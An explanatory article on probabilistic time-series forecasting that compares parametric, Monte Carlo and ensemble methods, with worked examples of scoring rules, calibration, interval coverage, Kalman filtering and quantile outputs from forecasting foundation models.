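# Ensemble, Monte Carlo and parametric methods of probabilistic time-series forecasting: their assumptions and costs

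## What a probabilistic forecast is and how it is scored

A time series is a sequence of observations at evenly spaced times, such as the daily sales of a product or the hourly wind speed at a turbine. At time $T$, a forecaster has the values up to $T$ and wants to predict the next $H$, where $H$ is the forecast horizon. A point forecast gives one number for each of those steps, while a probabilistic forecast gives a predictive distribution, which assigns probabilities to the possible future values given the data so far. Statisticians write the distribution for the value $h$ steps ahead as $p(y_{T+h} \mid y_1,\dots,y_T)$.

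Many decisions depend on the parts of this distribution that a point forecast leaves out. *Beyond Point Forecasts* (Besher, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) mentions health authorities planning hospital capacity, grid operators balancing supply against demand, and financial firms, whose risk depends on the tail of the distribution and very little on its mean.

Three approaches produce most probabilistic forecasts. A parametric method chooses a family of distributions in advance and computes its few parameters. A formula then gives the quantiles and probabilities.

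A Monte Carlo method draws many random paths from a model. Each path is a simulated future with a value for every step of the horizon. The share of paths in which an event happens estimates its probability.

An ensemble method runs or trains several versions of a model and collects their forecasts for the same time, which are called the members of the ensemble. It uses the disagreement among members as its measure of uncertainty, usually calculated as their spread, which is the standard deviation around their mean.

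The approaches can be combined freely. For example, an engineer can build a neural network that outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian (parametric), draw paths from it (Monte Carlo), and train it five times from different random starting points (ensemble). Besher and colleagues instead separate methods that wrap an existing forecaster from methods that build uncertainty into the forecaster itself.

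### A running example and four sources of uncertainty

A process small enough to work by hand will serve as the running example. Each value is 0.8 times the last one plus noise:

$$y_{t+1} = 0.8\,y_t + \varepsilon_{t+1}, \qquad \varepsilon_{t+1} \sim N(0,1).$$

The noise follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped normal) distribution, which is fully determined by its mean, here 0, and its variance, here 1. Noise terms at different times are independent. The latest value is 5, and the forecast covers the next three steps. The predictive distribution for the first step is Gaussian with mean 4 and variance 1.

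All the uncertainty in that forecast comes from random noise. Even someone who knows the equation, the 0.8 and the 5 exactly cannot say whether the next value will be 3 or 5. In practice, forecasters rarely know this much.

One reason is that the parameters are unknown. A forecaster has to estimate the 0.8 from past data, and a short record may fit 0.7 or 0.9 almost as well. Changing 0.8 to 0.9 moves the centre of the three-step-ahead forecast from 2.56 to about 3.65.

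The present state can be uncertain too. If the 5 comes from an instrument that is off by half a unit, the error carries into every later step. In this process the error shrinks by a fifth each time, so it soon becomes negligible. In the atmosphere, small errors like this tend to grow, which is a large part of why weather forecasters turned to ensembles.

Model error is the difference between a model's equations or structure and the process that generates the data. The real series might have a weekly cycle, or noise that gets larger when values are high, and estimating the 0.8 more carefully would not correct for either. A longer record reduces uncertainty about the parameters, and a better instrument reduces uncertainty about the present state. Model error is harder to deal with because a forecaster cannot determine its size from the model's own output.

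A method that represents only some of these sources will usually produce distributions that are too narrow. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, considered this almost unavoidable for weather ensembles, whose errors are typically larger than their spread suggests.

### Single steps and whole paths

A forecast over several steps can give either a separate distribution for each step, called a marginal distribution, or a single joint distribution over whole paths. The marginal distribution for a step can be obtained from the joint distribution by collecting the simulated paths' values at that step. The joint distribution cannot be recovered from the marginals alone, because they do not describe whether a high value on Monday tends to come with a high value on Tuesday.

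Take a shop that restocks once a week. Its forecast for each day's demand is a Gaussian with mean 100 and standard deviation 10, and the owner wants enough stock to last the week with 95% probability. Expected demand is 700 in any case. The safety margin depends on how the days move together, because the variance of a sum includes the covariance of every pair of days. If the seven days are jointly Gaussian, the numbers come out like this:

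| Correlation between any two days | Standard deviation of the week's total | Stock needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.5 | 744 |
| 0.5 | 52.9 | 787 |
| 1 | 70.0 | 815 |

The daily forecasts are identical in all three rows. If the owner assumes the days are independent and buys 744 units, but the true correlation is 0.5, the stock runs out in about 21% of weeks instead of 5%. Adding up the 95% level of each day gives 815 units, which is right only if the days are perfectly correlated.

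In *Foundation Model Forecasts*, Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues (2025) prove that for any continuous marginals over two or more steps, there are different joint distributions that share those marginals but give different probabilities to events along the path. Their examples include a retailer's total demand over a seven-day promotion, the chance that a portfolio's cumulative loss over five days passes 5%, and the crossing of a threshold. Multiplying the daily probabilities of staying below a limit assumes that the days are independent, which understates how long an excursion lasts in a series where high values follow high values.

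Assuming independent forecast errors is also a poor default when planning stock. Errors over a supplier's lead time can be positively correlated even when demand depends little on its past values, according to *One Global Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), the report on a winning entry in a retail ordering competition. OTexts' *Prediction intervals for aggregates*, a chapter of an online forecasting textbook, recommends simulation as the general way to get an interval for a total.

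Much current software still provides no more than the marginals. Perez-Diaz and colleagues surveyed time-series foundation models, which are large networks trained on many series so that users can apply them to new ones without retraining. Two-thirds of the models produced only point forecasts or per-step parametric ones. The original Chronos model samples paths, but its successors Chronos-Bolt and Chronos-2 output quantiles for each step, and their developers report better accuracy and much faster computation. Per-step quantiles suit a temperature alarm that looks at one minute at a time, but the shop would have to get the dependence between days from another source.

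### Calibration and sharpness

A distribution is harder to check than a number, because the world returns a single outcome and never the distribution it came from. Over many forecasts, though, stated probabilities and observed frequencies should agree. This agreement is calibration, which meteorologists call reliability. The simplest check is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside a stated prediction interval. For intervals $[l_i, u_i]$ and outcomes $y_i$,

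$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{l_i \le y_i \le u_i\},$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. A 90% interval should cover about 90% of outcomes. Meteorologists also use rank histograms, which test an ensemble across its whole range.

A forecast can be calibrated and still be less precise than it could be. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) showed this with a simulation in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*. At each of 10,000 times, they drew a number $\mu_t$ from a standard Gaussian to represent the current state of the weather, then drew the outcome from a Gaussian with mean $\mu_t$ and variance 1. An ideal forecaster sees $\mu_t$ and issues exactly that distribution. A climatological forecaster ignores the current state and always issues the long-run distribution, which has mean 0 and variance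 2. The ideal forecaster's 90% intervals covered 90.0% of outcomes, and the climatological forecaster's covered 90.7%. Judged by coverage alone, the ideal forecaster is no better, but the climatological forecaster's intervals were about 40% wider (4.65 against 3.29).

Sharpness is how narrow a predictive distribution is. It depends only on the forecast, whereas calibration also depends on the outcomes. Gneiting and colleagues propose that forecasters maximize sharpness subject to calibration. Calibration comes first because a forecaster can produce a narrow distribution simply by understating the uncertainty.

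### Scores that measure both

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into one number, which a forecaster can average over many cases. The formulas below are penalties, so lower scores are better. Gneiting and Raftery use rewards, which have the opposite sign, but most later work uses penalties, as *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes.

The logarithmic score is the negative logarithm of the predictive density $f$ at the outcome $y$:

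$$\text{LogS}(f,y) = -\log f(y).$$

The logarithmic score depends only on the density that the forecast assigned to the value that occurred. A forecast that placed most of its probability on nearby values scores no better for it.

The Winkler interval score judges a central interval $[l,u]$ with nominal coverage $1-\alpha$, so that $\alpha = 0.1$ for a 90% interval:

$$W_\alpha(l,u;y) = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}(l-y)\,\mathbf{1}\{y<l\} + \frac{2}{\alpha}(y-u)\,\mathbf{1}\{y>u\}.$$

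The interval score is the width of the forecast interval plus, if the outcome falls outside it, a penalty of $2/\alpha$ times the distance from the outcome to the nearest endpoint. For a 90% interval, $\alpha = 0.1$, so the distance is multiplied by 20.

The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, compares the whole predictive distribution $F$ with the outcome:

$$\text{CRPS}(F,y) = \mathbb{E}|X-y| - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}|X-X'|,$$

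where $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from $F$. The first term is the average distance from a draw to the outcome. On its own it would favour a forecast that puts all its probability on the median, however uncertain the outcome really is. The second term removes that incentive by giving back half the average distance between two draws. When the forecast is a single number the second term vanishes and the CRPS becomes the ordinary absolute error, in the same units as the data, so point forecasts and probabilistic ones can share a table.

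The formula works directly on samples. Suppose an ensemble has the members 2, 4 and 6, and the outcome is 5. The average distance to the outcome is $(3+1+1)/3 \approx 1.67$. Over all nine ordered pairs of members, including each member with itself, the average distance is $16/9 \approx 1.78$. The CRPS is then $1.67 - 0.89 = 0.78$. For a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ no sampling is necessary. With $z=(y-\mu)/\sigma$, and with $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ for the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian,

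$$\text{CRPS} = \sigma\left[z\,(2\Phi(z)-1) + 2\varphi(z) - \frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}}\right].$$

In the running example the correct forecast for the next value has mean 4 and standard deviation 1. Suppose the value turns out to be 3, and compare that forecast with an overconfident one and a very cautious one, both also centred on 4:

| Standard deviation | 90% interval | Winkler score | Logarithmic score | CRPS |
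|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.84 to 4.16 | 17.0 | 48.6 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 2.36 to 5.64 | 3.3 | 1.4 | 0.60 |
| 10 | −12.4 to 20.4 | 32.9 | 3.2 | 2.38 |

The cautious interval would cover practically every value this process could produce next, so its coverage is 100%, and its Winkler score is 32.9 each time. The correct interval misses one outcome in ten, but its average score, including the misses, is about 4.1. Widening an interval is an easy way to reach full coverage, but the Winkler score penalizes the added width.

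The overconfident row shows how the logarithmic score and the CRPS differ. The logarithmic score penalises an outcome ten standard deviations from the centre very heavily, so a few such outcomes can decide a comparison of average logarithmic scores. The CRPS penalises the same outcome only moderately, because the CRPS cannot exceed the average distance between forecast and outcome.

The narrowest interval with the right coverage is not always the best one either. Gneiting and Raftery simulated 100,000 forecasts of a process in which the variance of the next value depends on the current one, and compared three kinds of 95% interval. All three covered between 94.9% and 95.1% of outcomes. Intervals from the true conditional distribution had an average width of 4.00 and a Winkler score of 9.55. An interval that stayed the same at every step had a width of 5.45 and scored 16.09. The third kind,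 which minimizes average width at the required coverage, averaged 3.79 but scored 10.64. Its average width is lower because it shrinks to a single point when the variance is highest, which is when a user most needs an interval.

These scores are proper, which means that if the outcome comes from a distribution $G$, a forecaster minimises the expected penalty by issuing $G$. Gneiting and Raftery tested several scores on 16,015 forecasts of sea-level pressure over the Pacific Northwest, 48 hours ahead. They centred a Gaussian on the mean of a five-member weather ensemble and set its standard deviation to $r$ times the ensemble's own. The average CRPS was best at $r = 1.62$ and the average logarithmic score at $r = 2.41$, which was higher because the members nearly coincided in some cases. Both values are above 1, which indicates that the ensemble was too narrow. Some plausible scores are not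 proper. One is the density $f(y)$ itself, without the logarithm, which was best at $r = 0.05$, where the forecast is close to a claim of certainty.

### Scoring the joint forecast

Scores computed separately for each time step cannot detect errors in the dependence between steps. The shop's three sets of daily forecasts would get the same CRPS every day, although the shop would need a different amount of stock under each. Gneiting and Raftery's energy score extends the CRPS to paths by replacing the absolute differences with distances between whole vectors.

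Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Interweaving Marginals into Multivariate Sample Paths*, measured how much the dependence between steps matters. They sampled a set of values for each step from the per-step forecasts of three foundation models on 14 tasks. Then they varied only how they joined those values into paths, so the CRPS at each step stayed the same. One version joined them at random. Another used a Gaussian copula, which links distributions of any shape through correlated Gaussian variables. The correlation between steps $h$ and $h'$ was $\rho^{|h-h'|}$, which shrinks as the gap widens.

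With 100 paths, the linked version improved on the random one by 21.6% on a variogram score, which is based on differences between pairs of steps. The gain on the energy score was 2.65%, so a forecaster who used only that score could easily overlook the problem. Much of the improvement remained when Choi and colleagues replaced the estimated $\rho$ with one fixed high value for every series. The random joining was evidently a bad assumption. Choi and colleagues did not establish whether the copula recovers the true dependence, or test whether decisions such as the shop's would improve.

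## Parametric forecasts: assuming the shape of the distribution

In the running example the family is Gaussian, and computing its mean and variance for a future step takes a few lines of algebra. Applying the equation three times gives

$$y_{T+3} = 0.8^3\,y_T + \varepsilon_{T+3} + 0.8\,\varepsilon_{T+2} + 0.64\,\varepsilon_{T+1}.$$

The latest value is 5, so the first term equals $0.512 \times 5 = 2.56$. The noise terms have mean 0, so the forecast mean is also 2.56. Because the noise terms are independent, the forecast variance is the sum of their variances, each multiplied by the square of its coefficient: $1 + 0.64 + 0.41 = 2.05$. A weighted sum of independent Gaussian variables is Gaussian, so the mean and variance determine the entire predictive distribution.

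The standard deviation is 1.43, and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations to either side of the mean, from −0.25 to 5.37. The value 5 lies 1.70 standard deviations above the mean, so the chance of exceeding it is 4.4%. Finding the probability of a one-in-a-million event takes no more computation than finding the median, which is an advantage over simulation, but the accuracy of the result depends on the assumed shape.

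### How the variance grows with the horizon

The running example is a first-order autoregression, in which each value is a multiple $\phi$ of the last one plus noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Its forecast variance $h$ steps ahead is

$$\sigma^2\left(1+\phi^2+\dots+\phi^{2(h-1)}\right) = \sigma^2\,\frac{1-\phi^{2h}}{1-\phi^2}.$$

With $\phi = 0.8$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, the variance levels off at 2.78 and the mean returns to 0, so the latest value has no effect on forecasts far enough ahead. *Prediction Limits*, a set of university lecture notes by Hitchcock, applies the formula to 35 measurements of a colour property, with an estimated $\phi$ of 0.57 and a noise variance of 24.8. The 95% interval is 19.5 units wide at one step ahead, 22.5 at two and 23.8 at ten, so most of the widening happens between the first and second steps.

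The same reasoning covers the much larger class of ARIMA models (autoregressive integrated moving average), which predict a series, or its step-to-step changes, from past values and past noise. Any of these models can be rewritten so that the forecast error is a weighted sum of future noise terms. The weight $\psi_j$ measures how much one unit of noise still contributes $j$ steps later, and the variance is

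$$\operatorname{Var}(y_{T+h}\mid y_1,\dots,y_T) = \sigma^2\sum_{j=0}^{h-1}\psi_j^2, \qquad \psi_0 = 1.$$

Exponential smoothing fits the same pattern. In its simplest form, the forecast is a running level that moves by a fraction $\alpha$ of each new error. A unit of noise therefore raises every later value by $\alpha$, and the variance of the forecast $h$ steps ahead is $\sigma^2[1+\alpha^2(h-1)]$. SAS's *Equations for the Smoothing Models* lists this method as equivalent to an ARIMA model with one difference and one moving-average term. Hyndman, Koehler and colleagues derived exact variances for fifteen versions of exponential smoothing in *Prediction Intervals for Exponential Smoothing State Space Models*.

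The next table compares four models with $\sigma^2 = 1$. The smoothing models use $\alpha = 0.5$, and the one with a trend also adjusts its slope by $\beta = 0.1$ times each error.

| Model | Weight $\psi_j$ for $j\ge1$ | Variance, 1 step | 3 steps | 10 steps | 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression, $\phi=0.8$ | $0.8^j$ | 1 | 2.05 | 2.75 | 2.78 |
| Simple exponential smoothing | $0.5$ | 1 | 1.50 | 3.25 | 8.25 |
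| Random walk | $1$ | 1 | 3.00 | 10.0 | 30.0 |
| Exponential smoothing with trend | $0.5+0.1j$ | 1 | 1.85 | 10.6 | 137 |

All four forecasts are Gaussian with the same variance one step ahead, but thirty steps ahead their variances differ by a factor of almost 50. At long horizons, the model's structure, which determines whether a shock fades, persists or changes the slope, can matter far more than the choice of a Gaussian.

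Two models with identical point forecasts can differ in their intervals. OTexts' *Innovations state space models for exponential smoothing* describes an additive version of simple smoothing, where the size of the noise is constant, and a multiplicative version, where the noise is a percentage of the current level. If sales double, the multiplicative interval roughly doubles in width and the additive one stays the same. Some multiplicative models have no known variance formula. For these, the software in *Forecasting with ETS models*, a section of Hyndman and Athanasopoulos's forecasting textbook, simulates 5,000 paths by default and takes their percentiles.

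### The Kalman filter

The formulas so far start from an exactly known present value. When instruments are noisy, or when the model contains quantities nobody can observe directly, such as an underlying trend, forecasters use a state-space model. It has a hidden state $x_t$ and a measurement $y_t$:

$$x_t = F x_{t-1} + w_t,\quad w_t\sim N(0,Q), \qquad\qquad y_t = H x_t + v_t,\quad v_t\sim N(0,R).$$

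The matrix $F$ moves the state forward and $H$ converts it into what the instrument measures. $Q$ and $R$ are the variances of the process noise and the measurement noise. The Kalman filter computes the distribution of the state given all measurements so far, by alternating between two steps. The prediction step moves the mean $m$ and the variance $P$ forward in time:

$$m^- = F m, \qquad P^- = F P F^\top + Q.$$

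The update step then corrects them with the new measurement:

$$K = P^-H^\top(HP^-H^\top+R)^{-1}, \qquad m = m^- + K(y-Hm^-), \qquad P = (I-KH)P^-.$$

The gain $K$ sets how far the estimate moves towards the measurement. It is large when the prediction is uncertain and small when the instrument is imprecise.

Suppose the running example is measured by an instrument whose error has a standard deviation of 0.5, so $R = 0.25$. After many measurements, $P^-$ settles at 1.13, which gives a gain of $1.13/(1.13+0.25) = 0.82$. If the filter predicted 4 and the instrument shows 5, the new estimate is 4.82, with a variance of 0.20. To forecast, the filter repeats the prediction step without any updates. Three steps ahead, the true value has a mean of 2.47 and a variance of 2.10, compared with 2.05 when the present value is known exactly, so the instrument's error adds only about 0.05 to the variance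 by then.

The Kalman filter gives the exact predictive distribution when the system is linear, all noise is Gaussian and the matrices are correct. Linearity matters because multiplying Gaussian variables by constants and adding them gives another Gaussian, while squaring one or cutting it off at a threshold does not. If the system is linear but the noise is not Gaussian, the filter's mean is still the best linear estimate and its variance is still right on average, but the 1.96 used to calculate the 95% interval is no longer justified.

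The size of $P$ is another obstacle. The matrix has an entry for every pair of state variables, so a weather model with 100 million variables would need $10^{16}$ entries. This is one reason meteorologists represent uncertainty about the state with a small ensemble.

Fitting these models also depends on the Gaussian assumption. The probability density of the whole series is the product of the densities of each value given the earlier ones. For the exponential smoothing family, *Linear Innovations State Space Models*, a chapter of a 2008 book by Hyndman, Koehler, Ord and Snyder, gives this likelihood as

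$$p(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid x_0) = (2\pi\sigma^2)^{-n/2}\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{\varepsilon_t^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

where each $\varepsilon_t$ is a one-step forecast error. A forecaster who maximises it is choosing the parameters with the smallest squared one-step errors. Nothing in the fit directly tests the 30-step variances in the table above, which follow entirely from the model's structure.

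### Neural networks with a distribution head

A neural network can replace the linear equation and keep the assumed family. Its last layer, the distribution head, outputs the parameters of a distribution instead of a single value. A Gaussian head produces a mean $\mu_t$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_t$ for each step, with a function such as $\log(1+e^s)$ to keep $\sigma_t$ positive. Training minimises the negative log-likelihood, which is the logarithmic score summed over the training data:

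$$\sum_t\left[\log\sigma_t + \frac{(y_t-\mu_t)^2}{2\sigma_t^2}\right] + \text{constant}.$$

The first term penalises wide distributions and the second penalises errors that are large relative to the stated width. If errors in some situation typically have size 2, the bracket equals 2.0 for a $\sigma$ of 1, about 1.2 for a $\sigma$ of 2, and 1.5 for a $\sigma$ of 4. The network therefore learns to output a standard deviation that matches its errors on the training data. It can also learn that electricity demand is harder to predict at noon than at midnight, which a classical model with constant variance cannot represent.

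The squared error makes a Gaussian head sensitive to outliers. A single value ten standard deviations from the mean adds 50 to the loss. A Student-t distribution is also bell-shaped but has heavier tails, so outliers influence training much less. With the same variance and four degrees of freedom (the parameter that controls how heavy the tails are), the same value adds about 10.

Among time-series foundation models, Lag-Llama has a Student-t head, and Moirai has a head that mixes several families: a Student-t, a log-normal for positive, skewed data, a negative binomial for counts and a narrow Gaussian for series that are easy to predict. Moirai outputs the parameters for the whole horizon at once, which gives a formula for each step's marginal distribution but leaves out the dependence between steps. Lag-Llama outputs a distribution for the next value only, and needs that value as input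 for the step after it. Because the network is nonlinear, no formula like the sum of squared weights gives the variance at later steps, so the user has to simulate paths, as with the older DeepAR.

### What the assumptions are worth

Calculated intervals rest on four assumptions: the noise has the chosen shape, the errors at different times are uncorrelated, the variance is right for each time, and the estimated parameters are the true ones.

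Choosing the wrong shape matters most far from the centre of the distribution. The table gives the probability that an outcome lies more than a given distance from the mean, in either direction, under a Gaussian and under a Student-t with four degrees of freedom scaled to the same variance.

| Distance from the mean | Gaussian | Student-t, 4 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 31.7% | 23.0% |
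| 2 standard deviations | 4.6% | 4.7% |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.27% | 1.3% |
| 4 standard deviations | 0.006% | 0.48% |

In a daily financial series with 250 trading days a year, a move beyond four standard deviations would occur once in 63 years under the Gaussian and about every ten months under the Student-t.

A check of 95% intervals would not reveal the problem. The Gaussian 95% interval covers 94.98% of outcomes from this Student-t, because the two distributions agree near two standard deviations. The error is easier to see in the 80% interval, which covers about 86%. A forecaster who cares about extreme losses has to examine the tail itself, which requires a long record.

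Correlated errors have their largest effect on forecasts several steps ahead. *Prediction intervals*, from the same textbook, notes that the usual multi-step formulas assume uncorrelated residuals. In a random walk whose steps have variance 1, the standard deviation after ten steps is 3.16 if the steps are independent. It is 4.16 if neighbouring steps have a correlation of 0.3 that fades geometrically with distance. A forecaster who wrongly assumes independence gets 95% intervals that have the right coverage one step ahead but cover only about 86% of outcomes ten steps ahead.

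When the variance changes over time, prediction intervals can have acceptable coverage on average but poor coverage in individual periods. Suppose a series alternates between calm periods with a standard deviation of 0.5 and volatile ones with 1.32, in equal proportion. The overall variance is 1, so a constant interval with a 95% target would be ±1.96. It covers 93% of all outcomes, which is close to the target, but it covers practically 100% in calm periods and only 86% in volatile ones.

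The harm from treating estimated parameters as known depends on the length of the record, the model and the horizon. In Hitchcock's example of a straight-line trend estimated from $n$ observations, the correct variance at a moderate horizon is about $1 + 4/n$ times the variance that ignores estimation error, so with 100 observations the interval is only about 2% too narrow. For autoregressions with Gaussian noise, Helske and Nyblom (2015), in *Improved Frequentist Prediction Intervals for Autoregressive Models by Simulation*, describe it as well known that plugging in estimates gives intervals with too little coverage.

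The error can be large when it accumulates. In *Prediction intervals too narrow* (2014), the statistician Rob Hyndman uses a random walk with drift, which moves by a constant $c$ plus noise at every step. An estimate of $c$ from $n$ past changes has variance $\sigma^2/n$. Over $h$ steps the same mistake enters $h$ times, so the forecast variance is

$$\sigma^2\left(h + \frac{h^2}{n}\right).$$

Hyndman simulates 50 values, which give 49 observed changes, and forecasts 40 steps ahead. The correct interval is 35% wider than the one that ignores the uncertainty in $c$, whose true coverage is about 85%. Two functions in the same software package produce these two different intervals. Few models have such a formula for the effect of estimation.

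The running example lies in between. If a forecaster estimates the coefficient of 0.8 from 50 observations, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.085. When the latest value is 5, this uncertainty adds roughly 0.66 to the three-step variance of 2.05, so the nominal 95% interval covers about 91% of outcomes. Coverage would fall much less if the latest value were near the mean of 0, where the forecast hardly depends on the coefficient.

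### How often classical intervals miss

Forecasters have known for decades that these errors matter on real data. Much of the evidence comes from the M competitions, public forecasting contests named after their organiser, Spyros Makridakis. *Confidence intervals* (Makridakis, Hibon and colleagues, 1987) examined the 1,001 series of the first large contest. The share of observations outside the intervals was close to the theoretical share in the data used to fit the models, but much higher in later data for the great majority of series, horizons and methods.

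The size of the gap varies between studies. *A state space framework for automatic forecasting using exponential smoothing methods* (Hyndman, Koehler and colleagues, 2000; journal version 2002) tested an automatic procedure on data from two of the contests. Hyndman later reported that the nominal 95% intervals covered only 71% to 87% of the held-out values. *Forecast Combination* (2016) found a smaller shortfall for exponential smoothing on the 3,003 series of the M3 competition, where 95% intervals covered 90% of outcomes and 80% intervals covered 75%.

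Heavy tails are unlikely to be the main cause. As the Student-t calculation showed, a distribution can have far more extreme values than a Gaussian and still put 95% of outcomes inside the Gaussian interval. Coverage was also nearly correct within the fitting data, which suggests that the assumed shape was adequate for this purpose.

Hyndman's explanation is that the usual intervals account for only random noise, one of four sources of uncertainty. They leave out uncertainty about the parameter estimates, the choice of model for the past, and whether the process will change. The last two are forms of model error. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, likewise attributes narrow intervals to models forecasting new data less accurately than they fit the sample. A procedure that tries many models and keeps the one with the smallest errors tends to pick a model whose errors are small partly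 by luck. The estimate of $\sigma$ comes from those same errors, so it is too low.

*Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope* (2016) helps separate these causes by simulating 10,000 series from unchanging ARIMA models with Gaussian noise. When the fitting software was given the correct number of terms and estimated only the coefficients, coverage fell just below the nominal level. Estimating coefficients therefore seems to explain a small part of the shortfall in typical cases, and the larger part must come from choosing the wrong model or from changes in the process.

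Hyndman noted in 2014 that simulation could include the uncertainty from estimation and model choice, but that hardly anyone did so because it took too long. Faster computers can help with that, but not with a process that changes in a way not seen in the past data.

The 2018 M4 competition, which used 100,000 series, was a partial exception. Its two most accurate methods also produced correct 95% intervals, according to the University of Nicosia's *The M Competitions and their far reaching contributions to the theory*. The organisers knew of no earlier methods that had avoided considerably underestimating the uncertainty.

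According to *The uncertainty estimation of feature-based forecast combinations* (2019), the runner-up's developers averaged the 95% bounds of three simple methods rather than using a more refined distribution. The methods were the naive forecast, which repeats the last value; the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from one season earlier; and the theta method, which combines a trend line with exponential smoothing. The naive forecast treats the series as a random walk, so its intervals widen quickly. Including them probably compensated for the uncertainty that the other formulas omit. Coverage was correct on average over 100,000 series, but the intervals could still have been too wide or too narrow for some kinds of series.

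### Transformations, counts and mixtures

When the shape is wrong, the simplest repair is to change the scale of the data. Hitchcock's advice for noise that is not Gaussian is to transform the series, often with the Box-Cox family

$$z = \frac{y^\lambda-1}{\lambda}\quad(\lambda\neq0), \qquad z=\log y\quad(\lambda=0).$$

The forecaster fits a Gaussian model to the transformed series $z$ and converts the results back. If the logarithm of next month's sales has a mean of $\log 100$ and a standard deviation of 0.5, the 95% interval for sales runs from 38 to 266. This interval is skewed and cannot include negative values, which suits sales data.

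Converting back preserves quantiles but not means, so the converted centre of 100 is the median of sales, while the mean is $100\,e^{0.5^2/2} \approx 113$. Hitchcock points out that the median minimises absolute error, but a planner who adds up such medians across many products would underestimate expected total sales by about 12%.

De Livera (2022), in *Automatic forecasting with a modified exponential smoothing state space framework*, builds the Box-Cox transformation into exponential smoothing and derives the prediction intervals by formula. The method still assumes Gaussian errors, but on the transformed scale. The transformation's single parameter, $\lambda$, can correct skewness or a variance that rises with the level, but it cannot give the forecast distribution a second peak. When $\lambda = 0$ the transformation is a logarithm, which is undefined at zero.

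Zeros are common in retail. If a shop sells half a unit of a product per day on average, a Gaussian with mean and variance 0.5 gives a 24% probability to negative sales. A Poisson distribution avoids this by assigning probabilities only to whole numbers from zero upwards, and it gives a 61% chance of selling nothing. However, a Poisson distribution's variance always equals its mean, and real demand often varies more. The negative binomial distribution has a second parameter for the extra variance:

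$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \mu + \frac{\mu^2}{r}.$$

For a product with mean demand of 2 a day, five units in stock are enough on 98% of days if demand is Poisson. If demand is instead negative binomial with the same mean and a variance of 6 ($r = 1$), five units are enough on only 91% of days. The shop would run out about five times as often as planned, even though its forecast of the mean was exactly right. Besher and colleagues still list count data among the unresolved problems of probabilistic forecasting, especially data with many zeros spread over many locations.

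A mixture handles outcomes that fall into distinct groups. It is a weighted sum of simpler densities,

$$f(y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, f_k(y), \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k = 1.$$

A factory may be equally likely to run or stay closed tomorrow, using about 100 kilowatts if it runs and 20 if it is closed, give or take 5 in either case. A single Gaussian with the correct mean and variance peaks at 60 and gives a 38% probability to the range from 40 to 80, where demand almost never falls. A mixture of two Gaussians with equal weights describes the demand accurately.

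Each added component needs more data. Training can also fail if one component centres on a single training value and its width shrinks towards zero, because the likelihood then grows without limit. Developers therefore have to impose a minimum width. The tails of a mixture come from its components, so far enough from the centre, a mixture of Gaussians falls off as fast as its widest component.

### Quantile outputs

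A network can also avoid choosing a family by outputting quantiles directly. The 0.9 quantile is the value that the outcome stays below with 90% probability. To learn the quantile at level $\tau$, the network minimises the pinball loss, where $q$ is its output:

$$\rho_\tau(y,q) = \begin{cases}\tau\,(y-q) & \text{if } y\ge q,\\ (1-\tau)(q-y) & \text{if } y<q.\end{cases}$$

At $\tau = 0.9$, the pinball loss is 0.9 when the outcome is one unit above the output $q$ and 0.1 when it is one unit below. Raising $q$ slightly reduces the loss when the outcome is above it and increases the loss when the outcome is below. For any distribution, these effects balance when 90% of outcomes lie below $q$. The CRPS equals twice the average pinball loss over all quantile levels between 0 and 1, so a network trained on many evenly spaced quantiles approximately minimises the CRPS.

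Several recent foundation models output quantiles without assuming a distribution family. Google's TimesFM-2.5 and NXAI's TiRex output the nine deciles, from 0.1 to 0.9, and Amazon's Chronos-2 outputs 21 quantiles, from 0.01 to 0.99. The original Chronos also assumes no family, but it divides the range of values into bins and outputs a probability for each.

The deciles leave 20% of the probability in tails that the model does not describe. A user who needs a 95% interval has to extrapolate, which again requires an assumption about shape. Distributions with almost identical deciles can have very different tails. For example, a Student-t with four degrees of freedom, this time scaled to match the 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles of a standard Gaussian, differs from it by no more than 0.06 at any of the nine deciles. The probability of a value beyond 4 in either direction is 0.006% for the Gaussian and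 0.87% for the Student-t, about 140 times as much.

Adding more extreme quantile levels moves this boundary outwards, but those levels are harder to learn. Only one outcome in 100 should exceed the 0.99 quantile, so a series of 500 values contains about five such outcomes. Training on thousands of series helps to the extent that their tails are alike. Quantiles learned for separate levels can also cross, for example with the 0.8 quantile above the 0.9 quantile, unless the developer sorts them or builds the order into the network.

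Like Moirai's distribution head, quantile outputs leave out the dependence between steps. They may also be miscalibrated on new data, because the network learned them from a past that may differ from the future. Conformal prediction, which adjusts intervals using past errors, is a common way to correct the calibration.

### When a fixed head is enough

How much accuracy a fixed family costs depends on the data. Zhang, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *ProbTS*, compared many forecasting models at short horizons, of at most one main cycle of the data (24 steps for hourly series), and at longer ones. They also scored how far the values within a forecast window depart from a Gaussian. The three datasets that they used at both horizons had these scores:

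| Dataset | Departure from Gaussian, short horizon | Long horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| Traffic | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| Exchange rates | 0.30 | 0.11 |

Solar power at a short horizon had the highest score, 0.50, and every short-horizon score was higher than every long-horizon one. Some of that difference may come from window length, since a small sample looks irregular even when it comes from a Gaussian. The score is also an indirect measure of what a distribution head has to represent, because a regular daily cycle with Gaussian noise produces a non-Gaussian set of values over a day even though the forecast errors are Gaussian.

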